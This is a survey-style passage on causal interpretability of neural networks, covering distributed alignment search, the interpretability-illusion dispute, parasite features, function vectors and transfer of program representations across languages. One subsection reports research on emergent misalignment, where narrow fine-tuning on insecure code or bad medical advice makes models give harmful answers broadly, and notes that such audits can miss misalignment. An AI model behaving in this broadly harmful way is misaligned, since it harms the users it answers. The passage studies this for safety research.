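Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons are

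h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Replacing p in the algorithm gives two 1s, so the answer should be yes. But replacing only h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers no. The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

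Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Let the rows of Q be perpendicular directions of length one, which together span the subspace that is supposed to hold the variable. The swap is then

h(new) = h(base) + QᵀQ (h(source) − h(base)),

which takes the part of the activations inside the subspace from the source and everything else from the base. Training adjusts Q to make the algorithm's answer after the swap as probable as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers have to choose the layer and the number of directions, although an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number as well.

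The main test used a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain different ones. Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms that solve this task. For the one that first checks each pair for equality, the search found subspaces in the first layer with 100% interchange accuracy, while the best match using whole neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that stores only the first object's identity stayed near 50%, which is chance. The team also could not split the subspace for the first pair's equality into parts for individual objects, so the network seems to store the relation itself. These are the best scores from three runs, measured on the data used for the search.

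A second test, on the language model BERT, gave a different result. BERT had learned to predict whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for whether one word implies the other again reached 100% accuracy. But this subspace could be split into two parts, one for each word's identity, with 97% to 98% accuracy. It therefore stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, and a later part of the model still had to compare them.

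Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks. In small networks, the search could not raise interchange accuracy above chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, accuracy rose because many more random directions were available.

### Paths the network does not normally use

A search over so many directions might find one that produces the expected answer in a way the network never does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

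y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The third neuron carries information about x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always zero.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along the diagonal halfway between the first two neurons changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced x. The diagonal combines the first neuron's information about x with the second neuron's influence on the output, although the network uses neither neuron when it copies a number.

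Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as he gives something away, and stops before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the repeated name's position in that MLP and another in the residual stream. The second column below gives the percentage fall in the correct name's logit lead over the other name. At 100%, the two names' logits are equal on average.

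| Activations swapped | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction within the MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name, which is suspicious because swapping the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the single-direction effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which the MLP's second matrix maps to zero. This matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on its output. That leaves many possible false diagonals like the one in the three-neuron example.

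Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same test to the third neuron of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction and swapping along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the true path would count as illusory.

That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than one unit. Rescaling it to length one, as in an ordinary swap, makes the output 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The false diagonal then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Neither version of the test can separate the true path from the false one here. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates can turn the diagonal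 into the path that carries the signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes the general case, in which an exact match still holds after any invertible change of the network's coordinates. In a real transformer, though, the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also consider an interchange accuracy of 4% a failure to find anything. They cite scores of around 85% for the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used in the search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may share one signal, so a component that removes half the correct name's lead matters even if it rarely switches the prediction by itself. Wu and colleagues reply that halving a tiny lead means little. For example, a fall in the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%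 would halve its lead without changing any answer. They also object that in a second experiment, on recall of facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. They think a search should use many examples and then be tested on others.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Whatever the effect is called, a path that is inactive on ordinary inputs can't explain why the network succeeds on them. Researchers therefore need other evidence that a network uses the subspace they found, such as the circuit that earlier work traced in GPT-2.

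### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible map between activations and variables. A network may also store some variables in nonlinear ways that a rotation can't isolate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that meets five conditions.

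- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network solves the task.

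Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

In the example of summing three numbers, a complicated enough map could produce such a match by doing the addition itself. After the swap, it could identify the base and the source from their activations, calculate that the answer should be 13, and choose activations that make the network output 13. The network would then seem to have a variable for a + b even if it had none.

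The experiments used small invertible networks as nonlinear maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the equality algorithm well in early layers and poorly in the third layer. Nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the choice of map. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% on untrained networks.

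Nonlinear maps reached 100% on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, even for untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases it covers. One of the simpler algorithms for comparing pairs stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their maps.

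### Three ways to limit the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, so it could miss a variable stored in another way. Results for the largest model, which began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000, give the restriction some support. A large nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also supply part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in this case but say they can't justify it formally.

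Another option is to penalize the map's complexity, much as Voita and Titov did for probes. A map that does the addition itself would then incur a larger penalty. This requires agreement on how heavily to penalize complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide that. Comparing trained and untrained networks using maps of the same size avoids the problem. In the largest model, maps with only one or two layers matched the algorithm perfectly late in training but not at the start. Training had evidently made the variable easier to find, although a larger map could find it even in the untrained network.

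One can also require the match to hold on inputs that the search didn't use, assuming that an invented match will fail there. Nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, even in untrained models, but interchange accuracy was low when the new sentences contained only names that the map had never seen. A random test set is therefore too weak to rule out an invented match, just as it was too weak a test for models trained on small sums in plain addition.

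### False matches with linear maps

Even when the maps are restricted to linear ones, an intervention can make a model appear to follow a rule it does not follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a false rule of English, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The language model Pythia-1B does not follow this rule. But one direction in its activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another changes the number of the verb. A linear map can connect the two, so that an intervention that swaps the subject's gender also changes the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

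A suitable linear map provably exists whenever the two groups of inputs form clusters that are tight enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. The two directions can be unrelated in the model. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for rotations. In the experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates was flexible enough to find parasite features.

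The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might do so with a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, replacing "carry" with "no carry" for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation had isolated such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map isolated one that worked on held-out sums.

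The team then deleted the two-dimensional plane the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the plane is unused. But the geometry also looked wrong. When the team tested the real rule that verbs agree with their subjects in number, each input already lay in the region for its output, whereas in the two parasite cases the inputs varied along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one. The team could also connect the carry signal to changes in the answer other than ten, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

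This plane is probably not a carry variable, though Llama may still have one elsewhere. The results also show that high interchange accuracy with a linear map, even on held-out inputs, is not enough to establish that a model follows an algorithm. Deleting the subspace and examining its geometry are useful further checks.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, located causal variables on one kind of prompt, then tried to use them to predict which of the model's answers to changed prompts would be correct. Most of the work used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two kinds of change. The changes left the tasks the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

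Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations for a variable from the run in question and inserts them into runs on other inputs, which the model had answered correctly. In the name task, the variable is the position of the name to copy. If the new run's activations stand for "first", then inserting them into another sentence should make the model give the first name there. For k such sentences, the score is

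score = (number of sentences with the predicted answer) / k.

A high score means the variable still works as the algorithm requires, so the original answer is probably correct. Once researchers have located the variable, the method needs no further training and no examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared it with two common approaches. One uses the probabilities the model gives to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other trains a linear probe to predict correctness from activations, usually at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance) for one change in each task. It shows the best of the four confidence versions tested.

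| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | All examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Answer MMLU questions | Extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
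| Obey an instruction to conceal knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings and raised average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where researchers knew the algorithm well, as in the name task. For MMLU, they knew only how the model selects an option, which is weak evidence of whether the model knows subjects such as law or algebra.

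The last-token probe did much worse when the prompts changed. On prompts like its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.955 for prices, higher than the 0.907 of counterfactual simulation, but a new currency symbol reduced its score to 0.627. In the name task, rewording the prompt reduced its score from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing. Probes limited to the causal variables did better than last-token probes in some settings, but usually worse than counterfactual simulation. Value probing, which measures how clearly a classifier can read the variable's value, scored only 0.611 with Chinese names. Whether the variable still has the right effect seems to matter more than whether its value is easy to read.

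Subspaces with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers controlled the answer very well but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest using error prediction to choose between subspaces with similar interchange accuracy.

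The results have several limits. The changed prompts are unusual compared with the ones used to find the variables, but nobody knows how unusual they are compared with Llama's training data. The search assumed that the variables are linear, and people had to propose the algorithms. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model was usually right, so a predictor with the same AUROC would raise more false alarms in ordinary use. The team also tested Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, but only on the city task with unchanged prompts.

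Even so, correctly predicting a model's failures is stronger evidence than explaining its successes. All three algorithms for comparing pairs of objects give the same correct answers, so a network's successes fit each of them equally well. Researchers searching for subspaces can also adjust the map until it fits the successes, as the parasite features show. In Huang and colleagues' test, the researchers fixed the variable and the method before seeing the changed prompts, and the model's errors could have proved them wrong. Predicting that a model will be right is also a weak test when it is right 98% of the time.

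The forecast is still weaker than a prediction from the algorithm alone, because counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations for each new input and assesses an answer the model has already produced. Gao and colleagues went further by using a bracket-counting circuit to predict errors on longer lists. The equivalent for a full-sized language model would be predicting which kinds of input it will fail on before running it on any of them.

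## Transfer experiments: whether one representation serves many contexts

Transfer experiments test whether a model uses the same mechanism in different contexts. Researchers insert activations from one context into another and check whether they have the same effect there. Intervening on only one kind of prompt at a time can't show this, because a model with one adder for numerals and another for number words would pass a separate interchange test on each.

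### Function vectors and task vectors

The best-known transfer experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a capable model continues "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single task vector, which then controls what it does with the last word.

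Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer showed a consistent task, and then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. Some heads did much more than others to restore the right answer. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

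v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), over the selected heads h.

For GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the team built the vector from ten of its 448 heads. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raised its average accuracy without any examples from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

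These percentages cover only words the models got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector is more like a reference to a procedure than the procedure itself. It has much less effect in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task.

### Where function vectors stop transferring

How well the vectors transfer depends on how different the new context is. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested them on new wordings of the same task, across 12 tasks, 6 models and 4,032 pairs of wordings. In Llama-3.1-8B, a new wording reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on the tasks where vectors worked best, such as plurals and past tenses, and by 17.6 points on translation into Spanish. Results also varied widely between models. Even with the same wording, a vector for naming a word's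 category gave 90% accuracy in one model and 9% in another. Vectors generally worked better on tasks that a model could already do fairly well, which is further evidence that they redirect existing abilities.

Representations carry over less well when the format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly perpendicular. They then selected heads by a different criterion: their outputs had to be similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models they tested, the five best heads for function vectors and the five best for concept vectors did not overlap.

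The table shows which token gained the most probability from adding each antonym vector to a prompt ending in "salty →". The gains are in percentage points and come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended questions in French | start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
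| Multiple-choice questions in English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Concept vectors transferred more consistently but usually had weaker effects, so the most reusable representation of a concept was not the main one behind the model's answers. This fits poorly with the idea of a compact internal theory, which the model should both use to produce its answers and reuse across contexts.

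A task vector may also be too simple for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that it acts like a single example, made by mixing the examples in the prompt. In their simplified transformers, a model with one example (x₁, y₁) responds to a new input x with

prediction = c · y₁ (x₁ · x),

where c is a constant. The prediction is always a multiple of y₁. One such example can't turn "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", because the two answers lie in different directions. When the team tried two-way tasks of this kind on real language models, task vectors scored close to 50%, which is near chance.

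In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended function vectors from examples to written instructions. They found that models use largely different mechanisms for the two ways of presenting a task, with some overlap.

### Programs as a sum of parts

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because one computation can appear in many programming languages and researchers can run the result. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, propose that when a model is about to write a program, its internal state is approximately a sum:

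Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s).

Here f is the function the program computes, λ is the programming language, and s is the strategy, such as iteration or recursion. Z₀ is common to all tasks.

Sharing one representation across contexts saves dimensions. Suppose a mechanism takes 10 dimensions and occurs in 20 contexts, each of which needs 5 dimensions of its own. Storing the mechanism separately for every context takes 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while storing it once takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

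To test the formula, the team had to locate Z in the model. Each prompt began with a description of the program and ended with the same formatting instructions. A transformer stores the keys and values from each position so that later positions can read them. After the model had processed the whole prompt, the researchers masked the description by blocking access to its stored keys and values, then let the model write the program. The model could succeed only if the necessary information had already reached the positions of the formatting instructions.

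The researchers screened 26 models on 310 combinations of 31 tasks and 10 programming languages. The models that were best at programming kept much of their ability when the description was masked. The researchers used the keys and values at the closing instructions as Z.

Now suppose a prompt asks for a Java program that adds the digits of a number, and the aim is to make the model multiply them instead. The required edit is the average difference between the two functions in other languages:

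Δ = mean over languages λ′ of [ Z(product, λ′) − Z(sum, λ′) ].

If the formula holds, subtracting the states for two functions in the same language leaves only the difference between the functions. For example, one number in the state might get 2 from Z₀, 10 from "sum" or 30 from "product", and 3 from Python or 5 from Java. In Python, the totals are 15 for "sum" and 35 for "product", a difference of 20. Adding 20 to the Java total for "sum", 17, gives 37, the correct total for "product" in Java. If the model represented functions in unrelated ways in the two languages, the difference measured in Python would be useless in Java.

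The researchers used such edits in three tests, each harder than the one before:

- Transport replaces one function with another, as in the Java example.
- Installation starts from a prompt that names a language but no function, and adds the function.
- Composition starts from a prompt that names neither, and adds separately estimated edits for both.

A trial counted as a success only if the program passed six tests of its output. The team ran the experiments on two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, a recurrent network that processes one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single state. Edits estimated from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits estimated from the target language. Combining a function with a language also worked well, but combining both with a strategy was much harder.

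As a control, Christensen and colleagues repeated the tests on Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, and found no such reuse. This makes it unlikely that the method would find reuse in any network. But Pythia is bad at programming, so this result doesn't show that competent programming requires shared representations. A model that programs well without shared representations would be a more informative control.

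Another experiment changed more of the context at once. The researchers estimated the effect of a modifier, such as squaring or doubling the result, from prompts whose base function, language and wording all differed from the target's. An edit based on this estimate produced the right program in 48 of 160 cases for the larger Gemma, 71 for the smaller one, 88 for Qwen and 111 for RWKV. None of the control edits did. In all but one of RWKV's 49 failures, the output still showed the modifier in some form, so the edit had conveyed the modifier but the model applied it incorrectly.

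### One example, many languages

Christensen and colleagues also tested whether a state formed from a program in one programming language works in others. They showed a model an example of one of four algorithms with invented names, saved the state at the end of the prompt, and inserted it into a prompt that contained no example and asked for a different language. Each model had 360 combinations of algorithm, source language and target language, but the team inserted the state only when the model had passed an initial check. For every model except RWKV, this check required the model to still write the program correctly with the example masked.

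| Model | Combinations that passed the check | Correct after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 (100%) |

The last column is less impressive for Qwen than it looks, because about half the combinations never reached the transplant.

The inserted states were not simply stored copies of the example, at least in the transformers. When the source and target languages were the same and the example was visible, the larger Gemma repeated it exactly in 39 of 40 trials. With only the inserted state, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 trials but never reproduced the example exactly. RWKV reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials, so its state may hold much more of the original text.

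One of the algorithms, "kanex", adds one to every digit before summing, so 407 gives 5 + 1 + 8 = 14. In the larger Gemma, states from single examples usually transferred the algorithm correctly. But when the researchers averaged the states from several languages, the model left out the step of adding one and wrote an ordinary digit sum, which gives 11 for 407, in all ten target languages.

In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of a single invented algorithm. The stronger models could then write it in several other languages. Pythia learned it in Python but did not transfer it to other languages, even ones it otherwise knew. The stronger models' results are good evidence of reuse, though some of the algorithms were new only in name. For example, "Vantril" counts the distinct digits in a number, which a strong model could presumably already do in any of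 the ten languages, so the training may only have taught it a new name for that ability.

### Equal loss without the same reusable state

To study how shared representations arise, Christensen and colleagues built an artificial dataset from three "functions" and eight "languages". The functions generate sequences of symbols, and the languages determine which tokens stand for those symbols. For example, one function usually produces two random numbers from 0 to 2 followed by their sum modulo 3. All eight languages use the same three functions.

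The team trained one transformer that could attend to only eight positions at a time and another that could attend to all the preceding text. Both reached a loss within 0.001 nats of the best possible value, but in the composition test the limited model succeeded 99% of the time and the unrestricted one 9%.

The reason is probably that the limited model had to pass information forward before it went out of view, while the unrestricted model could leave it in the description and look it up when needed. When the researchers masked the description, the unrestricted model scored only 8% even with a correct prompt. Its 9% score therefore means it had no usable state at the end of the prompt, though it may have had a shared representation elsewhere. The same uncertainty applies to Mistral-Small-3.2, where edits at the closing instructions largely failed.

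Another limitation is that the main results on language models come from only four tasks, all simple operations on the digits of a number, and most conditions had only 36 trials. The researchers chose tasks that the models could do with the description masked, and picked the three transformers that did best in the screen. The results can therefore show what the state is like where one exists, but not how common it is.

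The source and target prompts also described each function in the same words. When the team varied the wording, most edits still worked, but fewer than before. Strategy edits could also carry traces of their source. A state taken from a Haskell program made Gemma write Java in a style it did not use when asked for the same strategy directly. The researchers therefore treat Z_S(s) as only the main part of the strategy's contribution and add a smaller correction that depends on the language.

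### Shared codes and separate codes

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether one code for many uses gives a shorter description than a separate code for each. They gave a model a situation, such as the values stored by a small program, and saved the model's hidden state before asking it to do anything. They then asked it to perform different operations on the same situation, such as running the program, checking a value or comparing two values. They counted two states as equivalent if both led to the same distribution of answers for every operation.

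The team trained small networks to compress the saved states, using either one code for all operations (the shared design) or a separate code for each (the local design). They measured distortion by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer distributions from the original and reconstructed states, which is zero when they match. They measured description length as the length of a prequential code plus a penalty for the design's complexity.

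| Model | Design | Description length (nats) | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Local | 1.508 | 0.343 |
| Llama-3-8B | Shared | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B | Local | 1.481 | 0.331 |

The two designs preserved the answers about equally well, but the shared one took fewer nats to describe. It also beat a design that mixed shared and local codes and another that spread the information over many components.

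To test transfer, Ma and colleagues trained the codes on two of three families of situations (relations between entities, program states, and proofs) and tested them on the third. Distortion rose by about 12% for shared codes and about 24% for local ones. The researchers think compression favours distinctions that carry over to new families, but they could not rule out that the local codes had overfitted the two training families.

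The advantage of shared codes also depends on the measure. In Qwen, shared codes remained shorter overall, but their description length rose slightly more than that of local codes between the training operations and the held-out families (0.179 versus 0.154 nats).

These codes come from networks that the researchers added, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the language model uses a shared code. When the researchers inserted codes from other situations, the intended change occurred in 91% of cases with shared codes and 72% with local ones. Blocking the internal paths associated with the shared code removed 75% of its effect, while blocking similar control paths removed 15%.

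The study also tested the method on 16 small networks of known design, and the method identified 14 correctly. It wrongly identified one of the 12 networks without a shared code as having one, an error rate of 8.3% against the study's own limit of 5%. All the data are artificial, and the supplement still contains drafting notes, so the figures should count as provisional.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and others at Anthropic argued in 2026 that the representations a model can put into words form a "global workspace", a common store available to many processes. Ma and colleagues compared their shared code with a version of this workspace, the "J-space". In Qwen, the two did about equally well when transplanted, and the shared code worked best in the middle and later layers. The similar scores make it more likely that both methods find widely available information, but they don't prove that the methods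 find the same directions.

### When the general solution is the wrong one

A representation that serves many contexts can produce bad behaviour in all of them. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and others have argued that this broad misalignment is more efficient and more stable than misalignment confined to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarize their conclusion as the claim that broad misalignment is easier to induce.

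Description length is one possible explanation. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". If all the training examples are medical, both rules fit them equally well, just as plain and modular addition do when every training sum is small. The analogy is limited because fine-tuning does not search for the shortest rule, and how complex a behaviour is for a model depends on what the model has already learned.

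The broad solution affects answers to some questions more than others. Li and colleagues measured each test question's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The type of question may explain some of this correlation, because for three of the four datasets the nearer questions also tended to be more open-ended.

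The same content also caused about half as much misalignment on average when the researchers presented it as code instead of advice. Soligo and others had found earlier that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed similar directions for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice, where the directions in the Olmo model had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

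An audit based on one kind of harmful data could therefore find a direction that transfers well between several datasets and still miss misalignment that came from another kind of data. The direction would be general enough to look like the model's representation of misalignment, but removing it could make misalignment worse in some cases.

### What transfer adds to a single intervention

A model's behaviour can suggest that it reuses parts of what it has learned, but good answers alone don't show that anything inside the model is shared. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of string operations and found that reinforcement learning helped the models recombine the operations in new ways. They propose that reinforcement learning separates reusable skills that had previously occurred only together.

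A successful intervention is stronger evidence of a shared representation if the researchers estimated the edit without using the target context, because unrelated codes for each context would then be a poor explanation for the success. Christensen and colleagues' edits are averages of differences, so they have no trained map that could do part of the computation itself, which is another advantage over distributed alignment search.

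Successful transfer doesn't show how much of the computation is shared. A model could have one label for a program that multiplies digits, but a separate mechanism for writing the program in each of ten languages. An edit that replaced the label would then transfer perfectly, much as a function vector can trigger a procedure it doesn't contain. To find out whether the procedure is shared, researchers would have to trace what happens after the edit, or damage the procedure in one language and see whether it fails in the others.

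A representation can also transfer across contexts when its content is wrong. Gemma's averaged state for "kanex" transferred to all ten languages but produced the wrong function in each.

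## Tests of whether a model holds the true law: orbits, board games and arithmetic

The error in Gemma's averaged "kanex" state was easy to spot because the researchers had written the algorithm themselves. Planetary motion, the board game Othello and arithmetic also have short theories that are known to be correct, so researchers can check what a model has learned against them.

### How a model extrapolates from a few examples

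A model's answers on its original task may not show which theory it has learned, because different theories can give the same answers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore examine how a trained model learns a new task. A few examples fit many functions, so any learner must favour some over others, and these preferences are its inductive bias. If a model has learned Newton's laws, it should favour functions that make sense under those laws.

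Their inductive bias probe starts with a theory that assigns a state to every input. The researchers create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each one, and examine that copy's predictions for other inputs.

One of their test cases is a walk along five positions in a row. It starts at position 1, and each token is "left", "stay" or "right". The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues gave every position a random label of 0 or 1. If a copy of the model learns that the first sequence has label 1, it should give the second sequence label 1 too. They calculate two scores:

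respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A model that gave every input the same label would get a perfect first score and a bad second score. The table shows both scores, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The untrained networks started from random weights and went through the same fine-tuning.

| Network | Pretrained? | Walk: respecting / distinguishing | Othello: respecting / distinguishing |
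|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM | No | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.47 / 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry a running state from one token to the next. On the walk, all the pretrained networks predicted a legal next move 100% of the time. Pretraining also made them better at treating equal positions alike, but the transformer still did so much less reliably than the other two. Scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five.

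### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His description predicts orbits almost perfectly but doesn't apply to other kinds of motion. Newton later derived the ellipses from a general law. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at distance r, is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

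where G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' coordinates in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. In one test, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. In another, they trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions on five samples of new systems. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include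 the distance.

A much simpler predictor averaged the nearest known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the search can find the law when a learner extrapolates from the right quantities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

The researchers also tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's whole path and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most results were poor. But the researchers didn't state in the prompt that the values were forces, so the models may have learned the law but failed to recognize the problem.

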